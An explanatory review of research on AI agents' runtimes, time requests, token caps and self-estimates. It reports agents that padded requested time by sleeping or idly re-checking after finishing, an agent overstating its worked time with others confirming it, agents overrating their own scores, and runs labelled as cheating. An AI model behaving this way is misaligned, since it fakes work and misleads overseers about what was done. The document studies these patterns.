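An agent asked to work for a stated time can meet the request by waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read transcripts of on-time runs, excluding the question-answering benchmarks, and labelled a run as working if the result changed in its last fifth or a job that the task needed was still running. All four of Fable's on-time runs were labelled as working, compared with 11 of Astra's 49. In 24 of the others, Astra re-checked earlier work, and in 14 it paused with a sleep command after it appeared to have finished. Sol used a sleep command this way in 3 of 13 runs.

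Astra slept in 29% of the on-time runs on longer tasks. It slept in 9% of all 158 Astra transcripts that the researchers could classify, which is the better figure for general use. This wider set includes questions and runs that missed the requested time, and the researchers found no further cases of sleeping in it. Re-checking was much more common, occurring in 74 of the 158 transcripts. Some of it may have been useful, since a second look can catch a mistake.

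These samples are small and come mostly from three benchmarks, so the percentages may not hold for other work. They may also undercount idle time. A sleep command is clear evidence of waiting, but a gap in the visible output could be either waiting or hidden reasoning. Agents can also fill time without sleeping. On one science question, Fable was asked to work for 75 seconds, had its answer after about 20, and kept checking the clock until the time was up.

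A measured runtime of eight hours is therefore only an upper limit on the time an agent spent working. Logging sleep commands, or the time of the last change to the result, would take little effort and give a closer estimate.

Asking for more time also usually left the score unchanged. The longest time requested for a task was typically 16 times the shortest, but the score was the same at both for 62% of tasks with Fable, 63% with Sol and 64% with Astra. The score was higher at the longest time for 23% to 25% of tasks, and with Astra it was lower for about 13%.

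Each agent ran only once at each duration, so some rises and falls are due to chance. If extra time had no effect, rises and falls should be about equally common. For Astra, rises outnumbered falls by about ten percentage points, and this difference is probably a better guide to the benefit of extra time than the 23% alone.

The small gain partly reflects the choice of tasks. Nearly a quarter of them are closed-book questions, and Astra's average score on the science questions was already 96%. Extra time can't change a pass/fail score on tasks that an agent always solves or never solves. Fable's comparison is further limited because asking it to work 16 times as long barely doubled its runtime. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked to work for an hour, but the difference could be luck because each request was run only once.

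Grading also added some noise. The researchers scored 56 runs as zero because they left nothing to grade, in some cases because the work was lost when the run ended. Of 47 submitted programs, 14 failed to build because the researchers' software had stamped the files with a date in 1970, so the researchers had to regrade them.

### Agents' estimates of their own runtime

When a report gives no measured runtime, people might ask the agent for an estimate instead. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested such estimates by asking agents how long a task would take and, after other runs, how long it had taken. To check the forecasts, they measured each agent's natural runtime on all 222 tasks.

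| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median natural runtime | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Typical size of the miss | 2.6 times | 3.8 times | 2.9 times |
| Average overestimate | 1.3 times | 3 times | 1.4 times |

Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, compared with 1.18 when it was asked to work for a stated time. This makes sense because an agent following a request can check the clock while it works, whereas a forecast requires knowing how much work the task will take. The natural runtimes also help explain the padding, since an agent that would normally finish in ten minutes has little left to do for most of an hour-long request.

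In a preliminary study on rebuilding programs, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both predicted that most tasks would take about an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 ran for 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5 ran for only 17.5 minutes, so its similar forecasts were about four times too high. Neither model's forecasts rose much on tasks that took longer, so Opus 4.8's accurate average does not show that it could tell which tasks would take longer.

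Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, had already found overestimates on 68 shorter tasks, most of which took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was about six times too long and GPT-4o's nearly four times, though two small open models underestimated. Garikaparthi argues that models misjudge how long they will take because they learn from their training text how long people take, but have no information about their own speed. Consistent with this, when the harder-sounding of two tasks was the quicker one, GPT-5 identified the slower task in only 2 of 11 pairs. On six multi-step tasks with tools, estimates were still off by a factor of 5 to 10.

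When models predict how long a task will take, they make some allowance for being faster than people. In the preliminary *AgentTime* experiments, Fable 5 predicted about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and Sol about three times as long. For one large program, Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes (about two years of full-time work) for a person.

The size of the overestimate depends on the tasks. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reported that Sol's forecasts were seven times too high on an earlier set of 235 tasks, compared with three times in the later paper. Part of this drop is probably due to the different mix of tasks, since the errors were largest on short tasks and closed-book questions made up a third of the earlier set but less than a quarter of the later one.

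*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found errors in the opposite direction when models estimated token budgets. It recorded complete runs by five models, replayed each run up to a given step, and asked the model for either a range for the remaining budget or a statement that the task was impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the estimates were too low more often than too high. In failed runs, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping when a model reported that the task was impossible would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

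The two findings are compatible if models underestimate both how much they will write and how fast they will write it. Suppose a model expects to write 10,000 tokens at 10 tokens per second, which would take about 17 minutes. If it instead writes 20,000 tokens at 80 per second, it finishes in about four minutes, so it has predicted half the actual number of tokens but four times the actual duration. This is only one possible explanation, because the experiments also differ in other ways. Lin and colleagues asked for estimates during a run, and mostly about tokens.

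Estimates made afterwards were much better, as long as the transcript contained times. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long its finished run had taken, on 23 tasks. The answers were almost exact with a tool that reports elapsed time, and nearly as good from the ordinary session. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcript, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's reached about 2.6. Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from short science questions. Without those questions, the typical error was a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

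Without timestamps, a model might judge elapsed time by the length of the transcript. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) proposed that language models link the amount of text to the time that has passed, and found that models could use token counts to judge which of two conversations had taken longer. In a preliminary *AgentTime* study with 200 runs each in Claude Code and Codex, the number of visible events in a transcript predicted runtime slightly better than the agent's own answer. The correlations were 0.91 for the count and 0.86 for the agent's answer in Claude Code, and 0.52 and 0.48 in Codex.

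An agent's statement about its runtime is only as reliable as the timestamps the agent can see, and anyone who has the log can read those directly. Confirmation from a second agent adds little evidence. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* describes a case from AI Village, a project in which several agents share a computer environment. One agent claimed to have worked for more than 80 minutes when 74 had passed, another confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third repeated it.

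Agents also judge their own performance unreliably, which matters when a run ends because the agent declared itself done. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores for rebuilding programs by an average of 20 percentage points. On one especially hard program, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70% but scored 7% and 14.5%.

### 3,442 attempts and 1,991 runs

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested three agents on 222 tasks at three durations, which makes 1,998 combinations. Their main results cover 1,991 runs because they left out seven refusals by Fable. In their note on costs, however, they state that the duration experiment took 3,442 agent attempts, and they don't explain the other 1,451.

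The researchers kept runs that reached the cutoff or ended in "other non-infrastructure failures", which implies that they discarded runs that failed for infrastructure reasons. They also reran refusals once, according to an appendix. Fable's seven remaining refusals can account for only a few attempts, so infrastructure failures are the most likely source of most of the rest. The researchers may also have rerun some completed runs that failed their validity checks. The harness swap added only about 250 runs, even with the provider check, so it doesn't explain the gap.

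Most of the 1,451 discarded attempts were probably short. The researchers requested more than 1,800 hours of work from the three agents, but all 3,442 attempts took only about 1,700 agent-hours. Fable's early stops explain part of the shortfall, but they probably didn't free enough time for the discarded attempts to have been long. The cost figures can't confirm this, because more than half of the $86,000 for model access is a flat valuation of weekly subscriptions.

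Discarding failed runs could bias the measured runtimes even if researchers discard them without looking at the results. Suppose the infrastructure has a 5% chance of failing each hour, and an agent asked to work for 60 hours stops after 10 hours half the time and works the full 60 otherwise. A 10-hour run has about a 60% chance of finishing without a failure, and a 60-hour run has about a 5% chance. If the researchers rerun every failed attempt until one finishes, about 93% of the runs they keep will be 10-hour runs.

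This bias should be small for most of the *AgentTime* tasks, where the requested time was minutes or a few hours. Astra's results show little sign of it, since Astra stopped early in only 3% of its runs. The few very long requests are more susceptible. A count of discarded attempts by requested duration and stop reason would show whether the bias was a problem.

### Longer requests and other wordings

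Only four tasks had requests longer than 8.3 hours, so each agent had fewer than a dozen such runs. With only one run per request, the averages over 222 tasks are much more reliable than the result for any one task. The harness comparison stopped at 80 minutes. How agents respond to a request for a day or more of work is still largely unknown.

All runs used maximum reasoning effort, and the results cover three agents from two companies. At a lower setting, an agent might finish sooner and have more of the stated time left to fill. Serving speed also matters, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used a mix of subscriptions, direct access and OpenRouter.

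*AgentTime* also used only one wording, and it did not test requests for a minimum time, such as OpenAI's prompt for the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture. "Work for a full eight hours" and "work for at least eight hours" set the same minimum, but an agent that runs for twelve hours has followed only the second instruction. The closest evidence on how agents follow a minimum is how often they worked for at least 95% of the requested time, but that figure includes short requests, which an agent may exceed simply because the task takes longer. Fable reached that threshold in 45% of its runs overall, although it stopped early on 89% of the longest requests.

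## Experiments that change the enforced limit

Raising the cap at which the harness stops a run can affect scores much more than asking agents to work longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised token caps above their usual levels and found average gains of about 12 percentage points on two benchmarks and little change on three others. In *AgentTime*, asking agents to work 16 times as long left the score unchanged on most tasks.

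### How the token experiment worked

The researchers, all at UK AISI, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the same harness. Each model made ten runs at each of 398 tasks, or nearly 24,000 runs in total. The tasks came from five benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench 2.0
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software projects
- FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check
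- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions
- HealthBench Hard, which grades answers in medical conversations against criteria written by physicians

They also reused earlier UK AISI results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must exploit a security flaw to find a hidden string, and on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network.

The runs could continue past their usual stopping point partly because the caps on the five benchmarks rose to between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, counting input, output and reasoning. The harness also replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model whenever a conversation passed 130,000 tokens. Without this step, called context compaction, a run would have to end once the conversation became too long for the model to read. Because input counts toward the cap, 10 million tokens last for only about 77 steps if the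 harness sends back 130,000 tokens at every step.

Third, an agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half the runs, the harness told the agent whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned) and ended the run at the first fully correct one. In the other half, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. After each submission, it prompted the agent to refine the answer or try a different approach. It ended the run early if three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

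McFadyen and colleagues recorded how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its best score, and used this to calculate what the results would have been under any smaller cap. This costs much less than running the agents separately at each cap, but it assumes that an agent would behave the same way under a smaller one. An agent that can track its remaining tokens might submit sooner when few are left.

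| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains are in percentage points, except on HealthBench, which has its own point scale. The FrontierMath gain is the least certain because it comes from only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems.

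Scores on the two software benchmarks look flat partly because the comparison starts at the top of the usual range. Their leaderboards limit clock time or turns, so McFadyen and colleagues checked how many tokens their own runs had used when those limits would have applied. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same research, starts lower and reports that increasing tokens from 1 million to 10 million raised performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. It also reports that more tokens raised performance on "maths and academic tasks" by about 22%.

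The post doesn't state whether these percentages are relative or in points. The 22% is almost certainly relative, because the paper's gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are both below 12 points over ranges at least as wide. On FrontierMath, the average success rate rose 11.7 points to 62.5% at 10 million tokens, a relative gain of 23%. If the 25% is also relative and holds for Terminal-Bench alone, the score there rose from about 53% to 66%. Most of that 13-point gain would have come before 7.3 million tokens, where the paper's comparison begins.

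UK AISI found that agents solved around 8% of its 71 narrow cyber tasks, or about six, only with 10 million tokens or more, and some of these took up to 50 million. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

### When a score is a lower bound

If an agent solves 50% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 60% within 10 million, it would probably solve some more with 20 million, because the harness stopped some of the failed runs while the agent was still working. The 60% score is correct for a cap of 10 million tokens, but it is only a lower bound on what the agent can do with a larger budget.

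Long tasks are the most likely to be cut off. UK AISI looked up the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, and found that this minimum rose with the time a skilled human would take. The fitted exponent was roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so an hour-long task needs about 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. (The post's own rule of thumb, thousands of tokens for a minute and millions for an hour, rises faster than this and is best treated as very rough.)

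Whether a curve counts as "still rising" depends on the threshold. McFadyen and colleagues required a gain of at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling before the cap. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so a curve had to rise by only 0.3 points over that doubling. Each Terminal-Bench curve combines 430 runs, so two successes during the last doubling were enough. All six models met the threshold on Terminal-Bench and all ten met it on the capture-the-flag tasks, but this doesn't show that a higher cap would have raised scores much further.

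A flat curve doesn't prove that an agent has reached its limit. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, the grading model may have stopped distinguishing between good answers, or the harness may have been a poor fit. Their rule against repeated answers ended 92–100% of the runs without feedback on HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, so a higher token cap alone would have changed little there. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of the runs without feedback used up all their tokens.

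The lower-bound argument also assumes that an agent doesn't lose a good answer by continuing. McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best submission, so their curves can't fall. When they scored only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. If only the last answer counts, a larger budget can lower the score.

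### Several submissions in one run

Part of the benefit of a larger budget comes from having more tries. Between the first submission and the best one, the success rate rose by an average of 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On HealthBench, it rose by 14.2 points even though the token curve was flat, probably because the first few short answers fit within 16,000 tokens. (For this comparison, the researchers counted a HealthBench answer as a success if it scored above the median.)

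Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points when agents learned whether they were right and 9.3 when they didn't. With feedback, the success rate rose from about 24% to 50%. That increase is equivalent to at least 2.4 independent attempts by the formula for the effective number of attempts, although the benchmark would count it as one run.

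Correctness feedback is realistic for software with a test suite or for a proof that a program can check. McFadyen and colleagues consider it less realistic for open-ended expert questions. People who ask such questions usually don't have the answer, so the 9.3-point gain is a better guide to what they could expect, and even that gain requires picking the best of several answers.

### Larger gains for newer models

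UK AISI concludes that newer models gain more from additional compute, and the paper's results support this on three of the six benchmarks with enough tasks to compare. Newer models' success rates rose faster with token use on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench. SWE-Bench Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench showed little or no such pattern. Outside cybersecurity, each comparison includes only six models, the newest from March 2026.

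Newer models mainly solved more tasks and solved them more reliably, but they didn't always need fewer tokens. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found no significant change in tokens used per solved task.

A low cap hides some of the progress between generations when newer models gain more from a higher one. UK AISI estimated time horizons for its cyber tasks at an 80% chance of success, whereas METR usually uses 50%. For the best current models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. Two estimates of how fast AI is improving can therefore differ only because the evaluators set different caps.

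### Dividing a fixed budget between runs

METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on open-ended machine-learning research problems, giving both the same total time. An agent could spend eight hours on one run or on sixteen half-hour runs, and only its best result counted. Agents at the time generally did better with many short runs. With two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

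McFadyen and colleagues have since made a similar comparison using tokens. They split a fixed total between one, two, five or ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten shorter runs | Total at which ten runs overtook one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench Hard | 10 million | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
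| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |

On the two question-and-answer benchmarks, splitting the budget helped at all but the smallest budgets. On the other three, which involve working with files and tools, ten runs did better only near the largest budget tested. This fits the restart calculation, in which short runs are useful only if each one has a reasonable chance of finishing.

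On FrontierMath, the newer models GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs of 1 million tokens each than with one run of 10 million. This is weak evidence because the test had only 12 problems, but it suggests that short runs did better in *RE-Bench* partly because the agents there got stuck early.

### Time limits of a few minutes

Experiments with clock-time limits cover much shorter runs and give less consistent results. In *TML-bench*, Pinchuk (2026) gave ten openly available models 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds on each of four prediction contests from the data-science competition site Kaggle. The harness enforced each limit as a hard timeout. For each combination of model, contest and limit, Pinchuk took the median score of the first five successful runs.

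In 23 of the 40 model-contest pairs, the median never got worse as the time limit rose. If time had no effect and the three medians fell in random order, this would happen in about seven pairs (one in six). More time therefore probably helped, although the gains could be small. Giving MiniMax-M2.1, the strongest model overall, five times as long reduced its prediction error on one contest by 2%.

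Part of the improvement may come from the instructions, because Pinchuk changed them along with the limit. At 1,200 seconds, the instructions steered agents towards XGBoost, a widely used prediction method. The paper's chart of average performance is also hard to interpret, because Pinchuk rescaled the scores separately at each limit so that the best model always scores 1 and the worst 0. If every model improved by the same amount, the chart would show no change. Because the medians include only successful runs, they don't show how many more runs finished with more time.

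*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to find and operate a specialised scientific model, such as one that uses images to estimate the distances of galaxies. The researchers also varied how much the agents knew about the model they needed. They tested every combination of these two settings and three others, running each combination five times on each of four tasks. The paper reports completion and score separately.

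With the largest language model, more time raised both the completion rate and the average score of completed runs. With the small and medium models, more runs also finished, but their average score fell. The effect of more time also depended on how much information the agents had. Agents that knew how to load and call the specialised model scored higher with more time, while agents with less information finished more often without scoring higher. On the galaxy task, agents with no extra information scored lower with more time.

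The average score of completed runs can fall under a longer time limit even if no run gets worse. Suppose 60 of 100 runs finish within five minutes and score 0.8 on average. With 20 minutes, another 30 runs finish and score 0.5 on average, so the average for completed runs falls from 0.8 to 0.7. If unfinished runs counted as zero, the average would rise from 0.48 to 0.63. The researchers found that the pattern largely held when they compared only configurations that completed under every limit, so the addition of slower, lower-scoring runs is probably not the whole explanation. They suggest that agents without enough information or ability may continue with a bad approach until they submit.

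In the main experiments, the time limit mattered much less than the information setting. The difference in results between the best and worst time limits was at most about a quarter of the typical variation between repeated runs, while the difference for information was about 1.5 to 1.9 times that variation. But in a follow-up with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had the largest effect of all the settings. The effect of a time limit therefore has to be measured for each model.

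### Memory and processor limits

Harnesses also limit the memory and processing power available to an agent. Anthropic tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six memory and processor settings. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement of the limits.

Raising the resource limit at first mostly prevented crashes. Allowing three times the recommended amount removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors, but the change in score was within the range of chance. Removing the cap entirely reduced errors by another 1.6 percentage points and raised the success rate by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, more than 2 points of that rise would be unexplained. Anthropic attributes this to approaches that need generous resources, such as running tests that use a lot of memory.

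The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, another software benchmark. With five times the memory, the score rose by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten runs each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the settings are documented and match. These experiments varied resources rather than time, but the two can interact. If a program compiles faster on a larger machine, the agent has more time for other work before it reaches its time limit.

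### Different limits under one benchmark name

Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets a separate clock-time limit for each task. McFadyen and colleagues report limits from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes, but a table in their paper lists a default of about 6 minutes and a maximum of 2 hours. Other papers that use the benchmark may apply different limits.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents*, capped each task at its official limit or 1,800 seconds (30 minutes), whichever was lower. A task with an official limit of 3.3 hours would therefore get less than a sixth of its usual time. If the median official limit is 15 minutes, the cap shortens fewer than half of the tasks, but these are the ones with the longest official limits.

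The clock counted only the time used by the agent carrying out the task, so the additional models that proposed and checked repairs used none of the budget. A continuation that was already running when time ran out could still finish. Scoring was also more lenient than a leaderboard's, because the agent could earn partial credit on a task for the share of tests it passed. The standard agent's 66.9% on 65 of the tasks is therefore not comparable with a leaderboard score.

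These choices don't undermine the paper's main comparison, which tests whether Wu and colleagues' recovery method helps. The comparison is fair because all the methods started from the same saved state with the same remaining budget.

McFadyen and colleagues ran 86 of the benchmark's 89 tasks under the same name, with a cap of 10 million tokens and repeated submissions. They say their absolute scores are not directly comparable with published results.

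### Why longer requests changed scores less

The *AgentTime* result is consistent with these gains, mainly because a short requested time restricts an agent much less than a low cap does. Suppose an agent needs ten minutes to complete a task. It fails with a five-minute cap and succeeds with an 80-minute cap. If the prompt instead requests five minutes, the agent may still work for ten and succeed, so requesting 80 minutes can't improve the result. Fable and Sol usually overran the shortest requests.

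The agents also differed in how they used the extra time. McFadyen and colleagues' harness kept prompting them to improve their answer or try something else, and in half the runs it told them whether they had succeeded. *AgentTime* did not use such prompts, and without them Fable often stopped early and Astra often spent the end of a run re-checking or sleeping.

The scoring also differed. McFadyen and colleagues counted the best submission in each run, so more work could never lower the score. *AgentTime* graded what the agent left at the end, so a late mistake could lower the score.

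The choice of tasks also matters, but it doesn't fully explain the difference between the two studies. The closed-book questions in *AgentTime* leave agents little to do after the first answer. Agents also answered Humanity's Last Exam without tools, yet it showed one of the largest gains. Those agents could submit many answers and receive credit for any correct one.

The two headline results are closer than they look. "The score was unchanged on 64% of tasks" and "the score rose by 12 points" can describe similar data, because a 12-point gain on pass/fail tasks can leave 88% of the results unchanged. Astra's score rose on more *AgentTime* tasks than it fell on. If all the tasks had been pass/fail, that difference would have been a gain of about ten points, close to the gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. Some *AgentTime* tasks gave partial credit, so the real average gain could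 be larger or smaller.

A direct test would give one agent the same tasks under every combination of a short or long request and a low or high cap. Neither *AgentTime* nor the UK AISI study did this.

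## How long agents ran in published benchmarks

Agents often finish long before their time limit. *Morpheus.AI* (Chandratre, Sharma et al., 2026) allowed four hours per run, but the median run took 70 minutes with one model and 44 with another. The paper also reports how many runs reached the limit and which failures were rerun, so readers can work out how much the limit mattered.

### A four-hour limit that rarely stopped a run

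Each agent read one of 15 biology papers and built a simulation of the tissue the paper described, using a modelling program called Morpheus. The researchers ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and the smaller GPT-6 Luna in Codex with five different sets of tools. Four of these let the agent run Morpheus and look at the results, while the fifth only let it write the model file. A separate agent, also running GPT-6 Luna, scored each simulation from 0 to 1 against criteria that the agents building the simulations never saw.

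The clock started when the agent's process started, and the agent could check the remaining time at any point. The harness blocked new simulations during the last ten minutes, which left the agent time to review its output and finish. Each simulation could take up to 60 minutes, and there was no limit on how many the agent could run.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 225 | 375 |
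| Median runtime | 70 min | 44 min |
| Runs that reached four hours | 4 | 0 |
| Mean runtime with the simulator | 105–110 min | 64–82 min |
| Mean runtime without it | 58 min | 27 min |
| Mean score with the simulator | 0.83–0.86 | 0.60–0.73 |
| Mean score without it | 0.55 | 0.11 |

The four-hour limit was 3.4 times the typical runtime for Sol and 5.5 times for Luna, so calling these "four-hour runs" would be misleading. Based on its mean runtime, Sol used about 365 of the 900 agent-hours allowed across its 225 runs.

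A longer limit would probably have changed little. If all four of Sol's cut-off runs had scored a perfect 1 instead of 0, its mean score would have risen by less than 0.02. This assumes that the other 221 runs would have scored the same under a longer limit. But an agent that saw 15 minutes left may have wrapped up early, and the log would show that as a voluntary stop. The number of runs that lasted into the final ten minutes would help show how often this happened.

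The 60-minute cap on single simulations affected at least one result. Sol's model of a developing roundworm reached the cap after covering only about 53 of the requested 87.5 hours of development.

Chandratre and colleagues also reported when they reran an attempt. If the infrastructure failed, for example because the sandbox broke before the agent started, a quota ran out or the model provider had problems, they started again with an empty workspace and the full four hours. They counted timeouts, invalid model files and failed simulations as results and did not rerun them.

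The number of reruns would still be useful because, as with *AgentTime*, rerunning interrupted runs can bias the results towards short ones. But the bias should be small at these lengths. With a 5% chance of interruption per hour, a 70-minute run would finish without interruption 94% of the time and a four-hour run 81% of the time.

The table also shows that natural runtime depends on the tools. Agents without the simulator stopped much sooner, presumably because, as Chandratre and colleagues suggest, they had no results to revise their models against. Agents with the simulator also spent some of their extra time waiting for simulations to finish.

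Longer runs sometimes scored lower. Among the setups with the simulator, Luna took longest and scored lowest when it had only the documentation and no web access. It ran for 82 minutes and scored 0.60, compared with 64 to 67 minutes and 0.65 to 0.73 in the other setups. Working without examples probably made the task slower and harder.

### Runs without a time limit

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) set no time limit. Agents received a scientific paper with its code and data, and a direction for follow-up research that one of the paper's authors had proposed. They had to do the research and write a new paper. In early tests, agents often ended the session without a complete submission, so the researchers relaunched each agent in the same workspace for up to five rounds, or until it judged its work complete. All the rounds together count as one attempt.

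The reported median times ranged from 2.9 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol to 19.5 hours for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. No submission met all the conditions the scientists had set. Sol's submissions met 75% of the criteria specific to the research direction, and DeepSeek's met 52%.

The paper reports 135 submissions in its text but 105 in the caption of its runtime chart. The first total is nine agents times 15 papers, and the integrity failures listed for each agent add up to the 114 reported in the text. The second total would be seven agents. The paper's list of tested models also has only seven names, omitting GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, although the results table includes both. The discussion of runtimes describes Sol as the only agent with submissions that passed the integrity check, but the table also shows passing submissions for Astra and Opus 5.5.

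The main results cover 135 submissions, but the runtimes in the text probably come from an earlier version with seven agents, so Sol may not have the shortest median runtime of all nine. The total of 1,943 hours averages 14.4 hours per submission for 135 submissions, or 18.5 hours for 105.

Lee and colleagues found no evidence that longer runs gave better submissions. They used Somers' D, the share of pairs in which the longer run did better minus the share in which it did worse. For different agents working on the same paper, D was −0.32 on the criteria specific to the research direction, so the longer-running agent did worse in about two-thirds of pairs, ignoring ties. The researchers point out that this is mostly because the slowest agents were also among the weakest.

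For the same agent working on different papers, D was −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.14). The longer run did better in between 37% and 57% of pairs, so a modest benefit is still possible. A difficult paper can also take longer and lead to a worse submission, which would hide any benefit of the extra time.

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed by the research organisation Epoch AI with METR, agents have to rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code. One run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Runs in many existing software benchmarks last minutes or, at most, hours, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

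The 19-day run probably failed. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode*, no model solved any of the largest tasks, although models that failed a task typically still passed at least 90% of its tests.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a set of bioinformatics tools with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The main text calls the task solved, but a footnote says that the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, and the benchmark counts a task as solved only if every test passes. The 14 hours may also come from one of the better runs rather than a typical one.

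The original experiments had no time limit, but Epoch AI now caps each attempt on its leaderboard at seven days and 10 billion tokens. The time cap would have stopped the 19-day run little more than a third of the way through. Each model makes three attempts at each of 30 tasks, so a full evaluation could take up to 630 agent-days. Epoch AI warns that the leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with those in the original paper, which also used a different set of tasks and mostly a smaller token budget.

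### Limits that cut runs short

Timeouts were much more common in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 20 large programming tasks. The tasks had limits of 2 to 10 hours and would take human experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours. The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness on each task five times, for 1,300 runs in total. No combination's success rate reached 30%. The agents didn't know the time limit, which the researchers acknowledge may have affected how they paced themselves.

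The researchers classified 526 failures on ten of the tasks. They labelled 165 of them (31%) as timeouts and 40 (8%) as premature stops. These figures probably understate both problems, because each failure got only one label, and cheating, poor testing and broken code took priority. An agent that submitted broken code with hours left would normally count as an implementation failure. A "premature" stop could also come late in a run. In the paper's example, an agent gave up near the end of its time with 778 of 780 visible tests passing.

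Some of the failures must come from runs outside the main experiment, perhaps pilots or repeats. Running 13 combinations five times on each of ten tasks makes 650 runs, but the researchers started with 746 failed runs. Crashes and reruns don't fully explain the difference. After the researchers removed 141 infrastructure crashes and 79 unclear cases, 70 failures remained on the task of building a C compiler, which had only 65 runs in the main experiment. The 31% may therefore not apply to the 1,300 runs behind the published scores.

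Desai and colleagues report token use instead of runtimes. The median run used 7.6 million tokens and the largest 877 million. They ranked the runs on each task by token use. The fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3%. An agent usually stops once it has a solution that seems to work, while a stuck agent may continue until time runs out, so this difference doesn't show that using more tokens makes an agent worse. In one run, an agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

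The harness also had a large effect on token use. The median run with GPT-5.5 used 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and 4.8 million in Codex.

### Agents that stopped too soon

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that agents gave up with most of their time unused. The agents had to write software for seven stages of analysing videos of fruit flies, and the prompt for each stage stated a six-hour limit. In the hardest stage, tracking the flies' bodies, four combinations of model and harness failed all 12 runs, after average runtimes of 0.3 to 2.8 hours.

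More time by itself might not have helped with body tracking. The agents had no correct answers to check their work against, and in 6 of the 8 runs that produced several versions, they did not submit the best one.

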